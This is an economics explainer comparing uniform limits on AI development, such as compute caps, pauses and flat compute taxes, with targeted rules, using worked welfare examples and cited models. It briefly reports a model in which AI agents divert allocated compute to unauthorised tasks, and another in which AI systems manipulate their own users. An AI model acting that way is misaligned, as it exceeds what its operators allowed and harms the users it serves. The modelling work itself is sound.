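# Uniform limits on AI development compared with targeted rules: effects on welfare

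## What is being compared, and by what measure?

A government that wants to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) can put one limit on every company that builds advanced models, or it can fit its rules to the company, the model or the use, and set the strictest rules where it expects the most harm. The idea of a general slowdown gained support in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety research and public institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the heads of several rival firms soon backed him, and that over 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools that such pacing would need. Critics warned that government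 intervention might mainly protect the leading firms.

A hypothetical industry has three developers. Two test their models thoroughly and hold back any that fail. These two are *compliant developers*, meaning that they already meet the safety standard without anyone forcing them. The third skips the tests. A regulator would stop only the third firm if she knew which one it was, but she doesn't. She can order all three to stop, which is certain to stop the careless firm but loses whatever good the other two would have done in the meantime. Or she can try to find out which firm is careless, which takes inspectors and time, and she may get it wrong.

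### One limit for all, or rules that fit

A *uniform control* applies the same limit to every developer, whatever harm each one causes. Some writers call it a non-targeted restriction.

The uniform limit people discuss most is the *compute cap*, a ceiling on the computing power ("compute") that a developer may use, either for one training run or in total. These two ceilings have different effects. Developers use the same chips to serve customers, to make models more capable and to make them safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that 45 per cent of compute goes to customers, 50 to capability research and 5 to safety. It also gives figures from Anthropic, where safety used about 6 per cent of research compute in one week of 2026. A ceiling on total compute lets the developer choose which of these uses to cut, and the developer need not choose capability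 research.

A *development pause* halts work that makes models more capable, including models that only the company's own staff use. A *deployment pause* halts the release of new models, while development may continue. Which pause reduces risk depends on where the danger comes from, and modellers disagree about that. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so a halt to releases would remove none of it directly. In one variant of their *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, new capabilities create risk only after a lag, once the firm deploys them, so a deployment pause would stop the danger in time. In the main version of that model, risk depends on how far existing capabilities are ahead of safety, so a development pause leaves some danger in place until safety catches up.

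A *flat tax on compute* charges every developer the same amount per unit of compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the FLOPs (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) that each company uses. Unlike a ceiling, a tax lets each developer choose how far to cut back, but the rate still doesn't depend on how dangerous the developer is.

A uniform limit applies the same rule to every developer but can burden them unequally. A compute cap may severely restrict the largest developer and never affect a small one, whether or not the largest is the careless one.

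A *targeted rule* varies in strictness by developer, system or use, according to expected harm. Examples are a safety standard that exempts models that pass an audit, a ban on AI in a few dangerous sectors, and a tax or licence whose terms differ between developers. These rules need information that a uniform control does not, because someone has to audit the models, identify the dangerous sectors or estimate each developer's expected harm.

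Most real rules fall between uniform limits and targeted rules. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for targeted interventions but accept that lawmakers will often have to decide whom a rule covers by using thresholds, such as the compute behind a model or the number of its users. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". A compute threshold applies the same rule to everyone above it and exempts everyone else, so it targets harm only as well as compute predicts harm. A uniform rule can also be made more targeted. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) discuss exempting firms whose models fall below a certain size and giving tax credits to firms that meet safety benchmarks. A flat compute tax with a generous safety credit is a fairly targeted rule. As they point out, such provisions add definitions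 to enforce and create more chances to game them.

### The benchmarks

The case for any of these rules starts from an *externality*, a cost or benefit to others that the developer does not take into account. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Externalities can also be good, as when a lab publishes a safety technique that helps rivals who never pay for it.

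A *Pigouvian tax*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an activity does to others, so that whoever causes the harm takes it into account. If a training run imposes an expected $10 million of damage on outsiders, the developer pays $10 million in tax. A flat compute tax is Pigouvian only if every unit of compute does the same harm. That is roughly true of strain on the power grid, since a chip draws about the same electricity whoever owns it. It probably isn't true of catastrophic risk, because a careless lab can create far more danger than a careful one using the same amount of compute.

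The *decentralised outcome* is what developers do when each pursues its own interest and no regulator intervenes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works out such an outcome for three labs racing to build an AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab puts half its compute into capability research. It keeps the whole gain from arriving sooner but counts only a third of the *hazard* its speed adds. The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred.

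The *first best*, at the other extreme, is the highest welfare attainable when a planner can set every developer's conduct separately. In the industry of three, the planner would stop the careless firm, or make it run the tests, and let the two careful firms carry on. No actual regulator has the knowledge or the power to do this across a whole industry, so the first best serves as a benchmark.

The *constrained planner* falls between these two, as an imagined regulator who has the same goal as the ideal one but can use only certain instruments. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a regulator can decide how widely a firm deploys AI, but the firm decides how much to spend on defending itself against cyberattack. The regulator cannot change the point at which the firm finds defence worth paying for. She therefore has to predict the firm's response and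 use deployment alone to manage both the firm's own security burden and the harm to others.

The distinction affects how the results of such models should be read. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, which raises the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy. A planner chooses how much capacity firms install but cannot control what the agents do with it. In the one-sector illustration, the market installs 1 unit and the planner would choose about 0.86. Pinter also shows that if owners could prevent the diversion altogether, the private and social choices of capacity would coincide, so no cut would be needed. The reduction of about 14 per cent is therefore the best a planner can do by limiting capacity alone, and should not be quoted as the amount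 of excess AI in the economy.

### What counts as welfare

Everything above depends on what the planner is trying to maximise. In the fullest ordinary sense, *welfare* is the benefit users get from AI, plus the profits of the companies that make it, minus the expected harm to everyone:

$$W = B + \Pi - D$$

Here $B$ is users' benefit minus what they pay for the product, $\Pi$ is profit, and $D$ is expected harm, the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The price drops out of the sum because developers receive what users pay. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), a minor preprint, uses almost the same definition of welfare.

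In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) distinguish two kinds of harm. The first is an externality, which in their model grows with the number of users and also harms non-users. The second, which they call "internalities", occurs when the system manipulates its own users into choices that leave them worse off. Users who foresee this can protect themselves by not buying. If they don't foresee it, their willingness to pay overstates what the product is worth to them, and a regulator who estimates their benefit from sales will be too lenient.

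Many models of AI competition use a much narrower measure. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race between developers in which the winner collects a prize, each competitor suffers a loss if there is a disaster, and no one else is included. Both of the Fudenberg and Koh models count only the firms' profits, which end permanently after a disaster. Gan explicitly leaves out consumer surplus (users' benefit beyond the price) and all catastrophe losses outside the labs' own stakes.

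These omissions bias the comparison in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Leaving out users understates the harm from delay, and leaving out the general public's losses understates the harm from a catastrophe. The second omission could be very large, because a serious catastrophe would fall mostly on people who own no part of an AI company.

Gan's figures show how the choice of measure can reverse a result. Under racing, the period he studies lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits the labs best, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 6 per cent. (The 75 per cent is an input to the model, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.) If there is no catastrophe, the winner receives a commercial prize and each lab keeps a fixed company value whether it wins or not. The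 labs' joint payoff is the total of these, multiplied by the probability of survival and discounted at 3 per cent a year for the wait. This comes to about 24 per cent of the total under racing and 79 per cent under the common rule, so the labs more than triple their expected value by slowing down together.

If all goes well, the same rule delays users' access to the strongest models by 51 months. Gan's model accounts for that delay only through the labs' discount rate of 3 per cent a year, though someone waiting for a medicine that a better model would help to find might consider the delay far more harmful. In the meantime, the common rule frees some compute for serving customers with existing models, but Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't be used to work out whether users are better off overall. Almost any full measure of welfare would surely still favour the slower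 path if the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, but the omitted effects on users could determine which path is better if that chance is much smaller.

Milder claims need the same care. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reports that some regulations leave both players "better off" than no regulation would, but the players in its model are firms and don't include the public.

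### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

People who argue about a general pause are often answering different questions. Critics show that a pause is much worse than well-targeted rules and conclude that it does harm, but it could still be better than an unregulated race. When supporters show that it is better than an unregulated race, they conclude that no better option is available, although that comparison doesn't rule out targeted rules.

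The best uniform control can never do worse than no control, at least on paper, because the planner is free to set a cap above anyone's actual use, which changes nothing. The case for a uniform limit therefore depends on showing that some tighter cap brings a real gain and that a government would choose a cap near it. In Pinter's model, the planner gains by cutting capacity from 1 to 0.86, but every further cut lowers welfare, so a cap at half the market level would get a different verdict.

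How close a uniform control comes to ideal targeting is a separate matter. One way to express it is the *share of the attainable gain*:

$$\text{share} = \frac{W_{\text{uniform}} - W_{\text{decentralised}}}{W_{\text{first best}} - W_{\text{decentralised}}}$$

When the numerator is the gain from the best uniform control, the share lies between 0 and 1, because an ideal planner could always impose identical limits on everyone. Where it falls in that range depends on how much the developers differ, which a small worked example can quantify. The share doesn't measure the size of the gain, so a third of a large gain can be worth more than nine tenths of a small one.

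Few of the AI models measure this share. Gan describes his common rule as "the best common share, not the best industry allocation", so his results compare a uniform control with a race and do not show what a planner could achieve by treating the labs differently. Acemoglu and Lensman do compare uniform and targeted taxes, and find that taxes that vary by sector can reach the optimum in their model, while a single rate generally cannot.

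In practice, a government must choose between a uniform control and the imperfect targeting available to it, and logic alone doesn't establish which is better. Targeted rules lose some of their advantage when the regulator can act only on what it can observe. Guerreiro and colleagues find that even taxes based on harm generally miss the first best when developers hold private beliefs about the risks, because the regulator cannot know how a developer who thinks the danger is small will view a given tax. The comparison should also include the cost of inspection.

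In the industry of three, a regulator with a reliable test should use it to stop the one careless firm. A regulator who can stop only one firm and has to guess which will, two times in three, shut down a careful firm and leave the careless one running. If the danger is grave enough, she would do better to stop all three. Real inspectors are more accurate than a guess but less accurate than a reliable test. How accurate they must be for targeting to work better than stopping all three depends on how much harm the careless firm would do and how much good the two careful firms would do.

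## How much can the best uniform control achieve?

Suppose an industry has two developers of equal size, one careless and one careful. Each chooses an amount of activity, $x$, such as the compute it uses in a year. The activity brings the developer a benefit of $10x - x^2/2$. One more unit is worth $10 - x$, so the first is worth nearly 10 and the tenth almost nothing. The careless developer also causes outsiders 8 units of harm per unit of activity, or $8x$ in total, and the careful one causes none. These numbers are illustrative and were chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

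With no regulator, each developer expands to $x = 10$, where another unit would bring it no further benefit. Each then has a benefit of $100 - 50 = 50$. The careless developer causes harm of 80, so total welfare is $50 + 50 - 80 = 20$.

In the first best, the careful developer stays at 10, and the planner cuts the careless developer back until the benefit of its last unit equals the harm it does, so $10 - x = 8$ and $x = 2$. At that level, its benefit is $20 - 2 = 18$ and its harm is 16, a net contribution of 2. Total welfare is 52.

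Now let the planner set only a single cap, $c$, for both. Each developer would like to run at 10, so under any lower cap both run at the cap, and welfare is

$$W(c) = 2\left(10c - \frac{c^2}{2}\right) - 8c = 12c - c^2$$

Welfare is highest at $c = 6$, where it equals $72 - 36 = 36$. A full halt sets $c$ to 0, which removes all the harm and all the benefit and leaves welfare at 0.

| | Careless developer's activity | Careful developer's activity | Total benefit | Harm | Welfare |
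|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 10 | 10 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Ideal targeting | 2 | 10 | 68 | 16 | 52 |
| Best common cap | 6 | 6 | 84 | 48 | 36 |
| Full halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best cap raises welfare by 16 compared with no regulation, which is half the gain of 32 from ideal targeting. The cap leaves the careless developer 4 units above its ideal level and holds the careful one 4 units below, and each of these errors reduces welfare by 8.

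Tightening a cap doesn't always raise welfare. Welfare is 20 without regulation, and it is also 20 under a cap of $c = 10$ or $c = 2$. Any cap between those levels raises welfare above 20, and any cap below 2 reduces it below 20. The right level for the careless developer is 2, so a regulator who imposed that level on everyone would leave welfare no higher than without regulation.

### A formula for the share

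The half comes from how unequal the harms are, and the same reasoning works for any number of developers with the same benefit curve. Suppose each further unit is worth $b$ less to a developer than the one before (in the example, $b = 1$). The first units a developer gives up from the unregulated level are nearly worthless to it and later ones are worth more, so a cut of $r$ units reduces its benefit by $br^2/2$. The cut also reduces the harm to outsiders by $h_i r$, where $h_i$ is the harm that developer $i$ does per unit.

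An ideal planner chooses the cut that maximizes $h_i r - br^2/2$. That cut is $h_i/b$, and it yields a gain of $h_i^2/2b$. The ideal gain averaged over all developers is $\text{mean}(h^2)/2b$.

A planner who must impose the same cut on everyone gains $(\text{mean } h)\,r - br^2/2$ per developer. Her best cut is $(\text{mean } h)/b$ and her gain is $(\text{mean } h)^2/2b$. Dividing one gain by the other gives

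$$\text{share} = \frac{(\text{mean } h)^2}{\text{mean}(h^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + CV^2}$$

where $CV$, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of harm divided by its mean. The second form follows because the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. In the example the mean harm is 4 and the mean of the squares is $(64 + 0)/2 = 32$, so the share is $16/32$. The standard deviation is also 4, so $CV = 1$.

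The slope $b$ cancels out, so a regulator can calculate the share of the attainable gain that the best uniform control captures without knowing how much a cut would cost developers. She only needs to know how unequal their harms are, measured by the standard deviation relative to the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the share is 80 per cent; if it is twice the mean, the share is 20 per cent. Doubling every developer's harm quadruples the gain from the best uniform control but leaves its share unchanged.

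The formula is a special case of one in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018), which gives the welfare lost when taxes on several products don't match the harm each product does. With no substitution between products, the loss grows with the square of each error in the tax rate. In the two-developer example, a flat tax of 4 charges the careless developer 4 too little and the careful one 4 too much, for a loss of $(16 + 16)/2 = 16$. With no tax, the only error is 8 on the careless developer, and the loss is $64/2 = 32$.

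Their method also covers partly targeted rules. If a regulator sets the tax according to a variable that predicts harm, such as model size, the rule closes part of the gap between a flat tax and ideal targeting. Under their assumptions, that part equals $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in harm that the variable accounts for. A predictor with an $R^2$ of 0.3 would raise the share in the example from 50 to 65 per cent. An $R^2$ quoted from their paper needs this conversion because it measures improvement over a flat tax set at the average harm, so a flat tax scores zero even when it is much better than no tax.

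The $h$ in the formula has to be net of any benefit the activity brings to outsiders. Suppose outsiders gain 4 from every unit, whichever developer produces it. Net harm is then 4 for the careless developer and −4 for the careful one, so the mean is zero and no common cap or tax helps. Ideal targeting would still gain 16, by restraining the careless developer and paying the careful one to expand.

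### When benefits or harms have a different shape

With a quadratic benefit curve, the first small cut sacrifices almost no benefit. The same is true of any smooth curve, as long as developers can expand as far as they like. This no longer holds when chips are scarce. Suppose there are only 12 units of compute, and the two developers split them equally. Welfare is 36 without regulation, and no common cap can raise it. Moving 4 units from the careless developer to the careful one would raise it to 52.

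Something similar happens if compute doesn't lose its value as a developer uses more of it. Suppose every unit is worth 5 and each developer can use up to 10 units. Unregulated welfare is 20, as before. Cutting both developers by one unit now loses 10 of benefit and avoids only 8 of harm, so the best common cap is no cap, while a targeted rule that shuts down only the careless developer would raise welfare to 50. If the harm were 12 per unit, each such cut would avoid more harm than the benefit it loses, so the best common cap would be a full halt, and a moderate cap would again be worse.

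The formula also assumes that harm is proportional to activity. If harm grows faster than activity, a uniform control does better. For example, if the careless developer's harm is $0.8x^2$, which is still 80 at $x = 10$, the best common cap is about 5.6. Its share rises from 50 to 72 per cent, because a moderate cut removes the most harmful units first.

Harm may also occur all at once, when the careless developer's activity passes a threshold. If a loss of 80 occurs only when that activity exceeds 9, a common cap of 9 prevents the loss, and each developer gives up 0.5. The cap then captures 99 per cent of the attainable gain. If the threshold is 2, the cap must also be 2, and it captures a third of the attainable gain. If the careless developer causes the loss by operating at all, only a full halt prevents it. A halt is worse than no regulation here, so the best common cap achieves nothing.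 People who agree on the size of a catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether a cap is worthwhile if they disagree about how much compute it takes to cause one.

Very large harms make the formula fail in the other direction. Once the careless developer does more than 10 of harm per unit, its ideal level is zero and a targeted rule has nothing further to cut. At 20 per unit, unregulated welfare is −100, and the best uniform control is a full halt, with welfare of 0. Ideal targeting gives 50, so the halt captures two thirds of the attainable gain. At 100 per unit, the halt captures 95 per cent. It still loses the careful developer's benefit of 50, but that is small beside a harm of 1,000. For someone who believes the danger is that large, the unfairness to careful developers is a weak objection to stopping everyone.

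The example also holds the harm per unit fixed. Real developers can spend money on safety, and a rule might make them spend more or less. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, quevivasbien models developers who choose their own level of safety, and concludes that changing what some of them pay for compute is not, on its own, an especially promising way to improve safety.

### A flat tax when developers respond differently

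When the two developers have the same benefit curve and the regulator knows it, a flat tax of 4 per unit has the same effect as a cap of 6, because each developer cuts back until its last unit is worth 4. The tax revenue moves from developers to the public, so it does not change total welfare. The tax and the cap have different effects when some developers give up compute more readily than others.

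The rule for the best flat tax comes from the economics of congestion. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, asked what a single price should be when people do different amounts of harm to one another but all pay the same. He found that the surcharge should be an average of their marginal harms, weighted by how strongly each person responds to the price:

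$$t^* = \frac{\sum_i s_i h_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the amount by which party $i$ cuts its activity when the tax rises by 1. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of course notes, derives the result and explains the intuition using a road toll. If the toll mostly deters drivers who pollute little, it does little good and should be lower.

In the two-developer example both weights are 1, and the best tax is the plain average, 4. If compute is three times as valuable to the careful developer, its benefit becomes $30x - 3x^2/2$. It would still choose 10 units without a tax, but a tax of 1 reduces its use by only a third of a unit. The best tax rises to $8 \div (1 + \tfrac{1}{3}) = 6$. The careless developer's use falls to 4 units and the careful one's only to 8, so the uniform tax achieves much of what targeting would.

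If compute is three times as valuable to the careless developer instead, the best tax is only 2. Most of the cut then comes from the careful developer, which is the wrong one to cut. A common cap reduces both developers' compute by the same number of units, and its best level is 8 in either case.

| Who values compute three times as much | Attainable gain | Gain from best flat tax | Gain from best common cap |
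|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 32 | 24 (75 per cent) | 8 (25 per cent) |
| Careless developer | 10.7 | 2.7 (25 per cent) | 8 (75 per cent) |

A flat tax is the better uniform control when the dangerous developer is the one that readily uses less compute when it is taxed, and a cap is better when that developer is reluctant to cut back. A lab that is racing for the lead and has rich investors would probably be reluctant. A cap also does better if the developers too small to be affected by it are the careful ones.

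All of this assumes that one developer's choices don't affect another's. Suppose instead that for every unit of business a tax drives away from one developer, the other picks up half a unit. A flat tax of 4 then lowers each only to 8, because each recovers half its loss from the other. The best flat tax now gains 8 out of an attainable 32, a quarter rather than a half. A tax on the careless developer alone would send customers to the careful one, where they do no harm, but a flat tax gives up that benefit. Jacobsen and colleagues show that substitution can also favor a simple rule, which loses less than the formula implies if it misprices close substitutes by similar amounts.

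The best uniform tax can even be zero when people respond to each other's behavior. In Struyven's example, two drivers each harm the other by driving. One responds to the toll and the other mainly to traffic. A toll keeps the first driver at home, the emptier road draws the second driver out, and the first is worse off. With the numbers in the notes, the best toll is zero. Diamond states more generally that the surcharge should be lower when the people who do the most harm tend to ignore the price but respond to congestion. The AI equivalent would be a reckless lab that can afford any tax and expands whenever its rivals pull back.

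Pinter finds this kind of interaction between sectors. In his two-sector example, adding AI capacity in the sector that makes devices leaves software relatively scarce, which raises its price. Useful work in software then pays better, so the AI agents there divert less capacity to unauthorised tasks. This reduction can outweigh the extra diversion in the device sector. A small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other, even though a small general cut was an improvement in his one-sector economy.

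### A compute tax or a compute cap?

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator knows what compute is worth to developers. In practice she has to guess, which affects a tax and a cap differently. Under a tax, she knows what the last unit of compute will cost a developer but not how much compute the developer will use, and under a cap the reverse is true.

The standard treatment dates from 1974, when Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which of these errors is worse. Translated into harm from compute, his result for a single developer is

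$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2b^2}\,(b - d)$$

where $\Delta$ is the advantage of the tax over the cap and $\sigma^2$ measures how uncertain the regulator is about the value of compute to the developer. As before, $b$ is how fast that value falls with each further unit. The new term, $d$, is how fast the harm from each further unit rises. A tax is better if $b$ is larger than $d$, and a cap is better if $d$ is larger.

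Suppose a developer's marginal benefit at $x$ units is equally likely to be $12 - x$ or $8 - x$, and the regulator can't tell which. If marginal harm is always 4, a tax of 4 per unit leads the developer to choose the optimal level in either case, 8 units or 4. A cap of 6 units misses the optimum by 2 units in either case, which reduces welfare by 2. If marginal harm instead rises by 2 with each unit and equals 4 at the sixth, the optimal levels are about 6.7 and 5.3. The cap then reduces welfare by only 0.7, while the same tax still leads to 8 or 4 units and reduces welfare by 2.7.

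Weitzman's examples of steeply rising harm include pollution at the level that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and an emergency airlift, where too few planes would be a disaster and setting a price for flights leaves the number of flights uncertain. He also thought a badly chosen price could do great damage in more situations than a badly chosen quantity could. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the newsletter writer felipecalerof applies the same reasoning to AI. A hard cap suits harm from misaligned systems because that harm may jump from nothing to catastrophe, while a tax suits unemployment and other social harms because they should grow more smoothly with the use of AI.

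The argument for a cap is weaker, though, if nobody knows where the jump is. Suppose a catastrophe with a harm of 80 will strike at some level of compute between 0 and 10, with every level equally likely. Each extra unit of compute then adds a tenth to the probability of catastrophe and 8 to the expected harm. Expected harm therefore rises smoothly as $8x$, like the careless developer's, so Weitzman's test favours a tax. A hard cap is better when the regulator has some idea where the jump is, but she has much less reason to prefer one if she only fears that a jump exists.

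Two further points in Weitzman's paper do favour caps for AI. Uncertainty about harm normally doesn't affect the comparison, but it does if harm tends to be high when the value of compute is high. That seems quite likely here, since a better training method could make each chip both more profitable and more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would respond to the discovery by using more compute just when they should use less. Weitzman also found that a tax performs better relative to a cap when there are many producers with independent costs, because the producers who can cut most cheaply then cut the most. Only a few developers work at the frontier of AI, and they use similar chips and methods, so this advantage is probably small.

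A tax also weakens over time if nobody adjusts it. felipecalerof points out that developers will pay more for compute as AI becomes more valuable, so a fixed rate restrains them less each year. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on purchases of data-centre compute might naturally be a percentage of the price. The charge per unit would then fall whenever compute got cheaper, even if the compute were no safer.

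Tradable permits combine a cap on the total with a market price. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a proposal by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of computing hardware and robots and sell permits to the highest bidder. Trading moves compute to whoever values it most, which is efficient if every unit does the same harm but can backfire otherwise. In the case where compute is three times as valuable to the careless developer, a fixed cap of 8 units each produces a gain of 8. If the two can trade those 16 units, the careless developer buys one from the careful one and the gain drops to 2. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* concludes, in a general setting, that fixed limits can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If the benefits of regulating each good are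 independent of one another, tradable limits are never the best instrument.

A more basic objection is that the regulator need not choose between a flat tax rate and a fixed limit. Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that Weitzman's case for quantities holds only if the tax rate must stay the same however much harm a firm does. A cap is equivalent to a tax schedule with a rate of zero up to the limit and an infinite rate beyond it. A schedule that tracks expected harm would do better than either a cap or a flat rate. To design it, the regulator needs to know only the expected harm at each level of activity, whereas the best cap also requires an estimate of what restraint costs the firm. Weitzman had set such schedules aside because complicated signals are costly to use, but Kaplow and Shavell reply that people manage well enough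 with a graduated income tax. felipecalerof's proposal, a progressive tax on research compute up to a hard cap, comes close to such a schedule.

The schedule is harder to write when the danger depends on the whole industry's compute, because each developer's rate then depends on what the others do. No developer would know its exact rate until the regulator had added up the industry's compute at the end of the period. Kaplow and Shavell think taxes still keep their advantage in practice. But they had pollutants such as sulphur dioxide in mind, and a tax bill that arrives afterwards is less useful against a catastrophe.

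A more sophisticated common schedule doesn't help with the original problem in the two-developer example either. The careless and careful developers there have identical benefits, so they will make the same choice under any schedule they share. Such a schedule can achieve at most 36. To get closer to 52, the regulator has to treat the two developers differently.

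## What is lost when a limit cannot differ between uses or sectors?

A regulator who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones may still be able to tell whether an AI system runs in a hospital or on a social network. Acemoglu and Lensman ask what she can achieve with rules that vary by sector, and what she loses if she must apply one rule to every sector. Their model is about who uses a new technology and when. The technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the regulator does, so a uniform limit here means a common tax on use or a pause in deployment. The model doesn't cover a compute cap that would slow the improvement.

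### Why wait for a better technology?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology, which produces $Q_O$ a year, or a new one, which produces $\alpha Q_N$. Both improve over time, but the new one improves faster. At the start, nobody knows whether the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. If it does, each sector $i$ using it suffers damage of $\delta_i Q_N$ a year, so a more capable technology does more damage. Some of these sectors will be unable to go back to the old technology. For example, secondary schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

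Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen. In one numerical example, that probability starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if it is going to happen, takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40.

A sector should switch once the extra output it gets now is worth more than the risk of being stuck:

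$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta_i - \alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. The terms in the bracket are the permanent yearly losses of a stuck sector, namely the old technology's output and any damage in excess of the new technology's output. The growth rates $g_O$ and $g_N$ and the discount rate $\rho$ convert these yearly losses into a present value.

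The right-hand side is larger for sectors where the new technology could do more harm, so those sectors should wait longer to adopt it. At any date, only sectors with $\delta_i$ below a cutoff, $L$, should be using the new technology. The cutoff rises as disaster comes to seem less likely and the new technology becomes more productive relative to the old one, so the best path is gradual. If every sector switched at once, society would gain some extra output in the early years but might be left with half its economy stuck using a harmful technology.

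In the example, the two technologies start out equally good, damage ranges from one to five times output, and half the sectors that switch cannot switch back. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. Under the formula, no sector should switch for the first 18 years with these numbers. About 78 per cent of sectors should have switched by year 40, up from 29 per cent at year 30, and all of them by year 43.

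If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year, the first sectors should switch after only 9 years, because the technology is soon much better than the old one. But just 30 per cent of sectors should have switched by year 40, and the last should wait almost 60 years. Faster growth greatly increases the loss from a permanent mistake. In a sector where damage is three times output, being stuck with the new technology means a net loss of $2Q_N$ a year. The present value of that loss is 143 times $Q_N$ when growth is 2.6 per cent and 1,000 times $Q_N$ when it is 3.8 per cent. The loss from a year's delay is never more than a year's output.

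Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth eventually calls for slower adoption, but only for damage that exceeds the technology's output and grows with its capabilities. If damage is smaller than output, faster growth speeds up the best adoption path. They show in the working-paper version that the same is true if damage is a fixed amount. The 60-year figure is also fragile because it comes from a growth rate just below the 4 per cent discount rate, and present values become infinite when growth reaches that rate.

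The case for waiting also depends on how society learns. In the model, evidence about the danger arrives at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can learn about the danger only by using the technology, a ban in every sector would stop the learning that might justify lifting it, while people could still learn from use in other sectors if the ban covered only a few.

### One tax or many

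Without regulation, firms switch too early because they bear only $\gamma_i$ of the full damage $\delta_i$. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that bear the square root of the full damage, so firms in a sector that does 5 units of damage bear only 2.2. At the lower growth rate, all sectors then switch within about 31 years instead of 43.

A tax that differs by sector can correct this completely. The right tax on sector $i$ is

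$$\tau_i = \mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{\delta_i - \gamma_i}{\rho - g_N}\,Q_N$$

which is a Pigouvian tax on the expected damage that the firm ignores. It should rise as the technology becomes more capable and fall as a disaster becomes less likely. That this tax reaches the optimum is a theorem, although it holds only if firms judge the risk of disaster as the planner does.

A single tax can sometimes also reach the optimum, even when sectors differ greatly in harm. Firms in more harmful sectors may bear more damage themselves, which makes them more reluctant to switch. In the two-developer example, by contrast, both developers reacted to any common schedule in the same way.

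Suppose the cutoff $L$ is 4 and firms count only the square root of the damage they do. A firm at the cutoff counts 2, so the regulator sets a tax worth another 2. With the tax, a firm that does 2.25 of damage counts $1.5 + 2 = 3.5$ and correctly switches, while a firm that does 5 counts $2.2 + 2 = 4.2$ and correctly waits. The tax has to be exactly right only for the firm at the cutoff, because firms that do more damage already count more.

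Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a common tax can always reach the optimum only if the private and social orders match in this way, because it can delay everyone but can't change who goes first. The two orders may well differ for AI, as the earlier example of disinformation on social media suggests.

Suppose, hypothetically, that AI does damage of 5 in social media, of which firms bear 1, and damage of 2 in accounting, all of which firms bear. If the cutoff $L$ is 3, accounting should switch to AI and social media should wait. In this model, the net value of a sector's switch is proportional to $L - \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the sector's damage. This difference is $+1$ for accounting and $-2$ for social media.

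| | Social media | Accounting | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Switches | Switches | −1 |
| Common tax of 1.5 | Switches | Waits | −2 |
| Common tax of 2 or more | Waits | Waits | 0 |
| Ban in social media only | Waits | Switches | +1 |

The best common tax achieves half the attainable gain by deterring everyone from switching. A moderate tax is worse than none because it deters only the harmless sector. Once the cutoff reaches 4, switching is worth $+2$ in accounting and $-1$ in social media, so the best common tax is zero. A ban on switching in social media alone would still raise welfare from 1 to 2.

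The same thing happens across the whole economy if the most harmful sectors are always those where firms bear the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the best common tax then acts as a general pause on deployment, keeping every sector out until a certain date and letting them all in afterwards. With damage spread evenly between 1 and 5 and growth of 2.6 per cent, the date is about year 35, when exactly half the sectors should be using the technology. The tax therefore delays the sectors that should have switched earlier and admits the rest too soon.

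### A ban on the most harmful uses

A regulator who cannot set a separate tax for every sector may still be able to set a single threshold for expected damage. Sectors below the threshold can use the technology freely, and sectors above it must wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this policy a regulatory sandbox and prove that some version of it improves on no regulation whenever firms in every sector bear less than the full damage.

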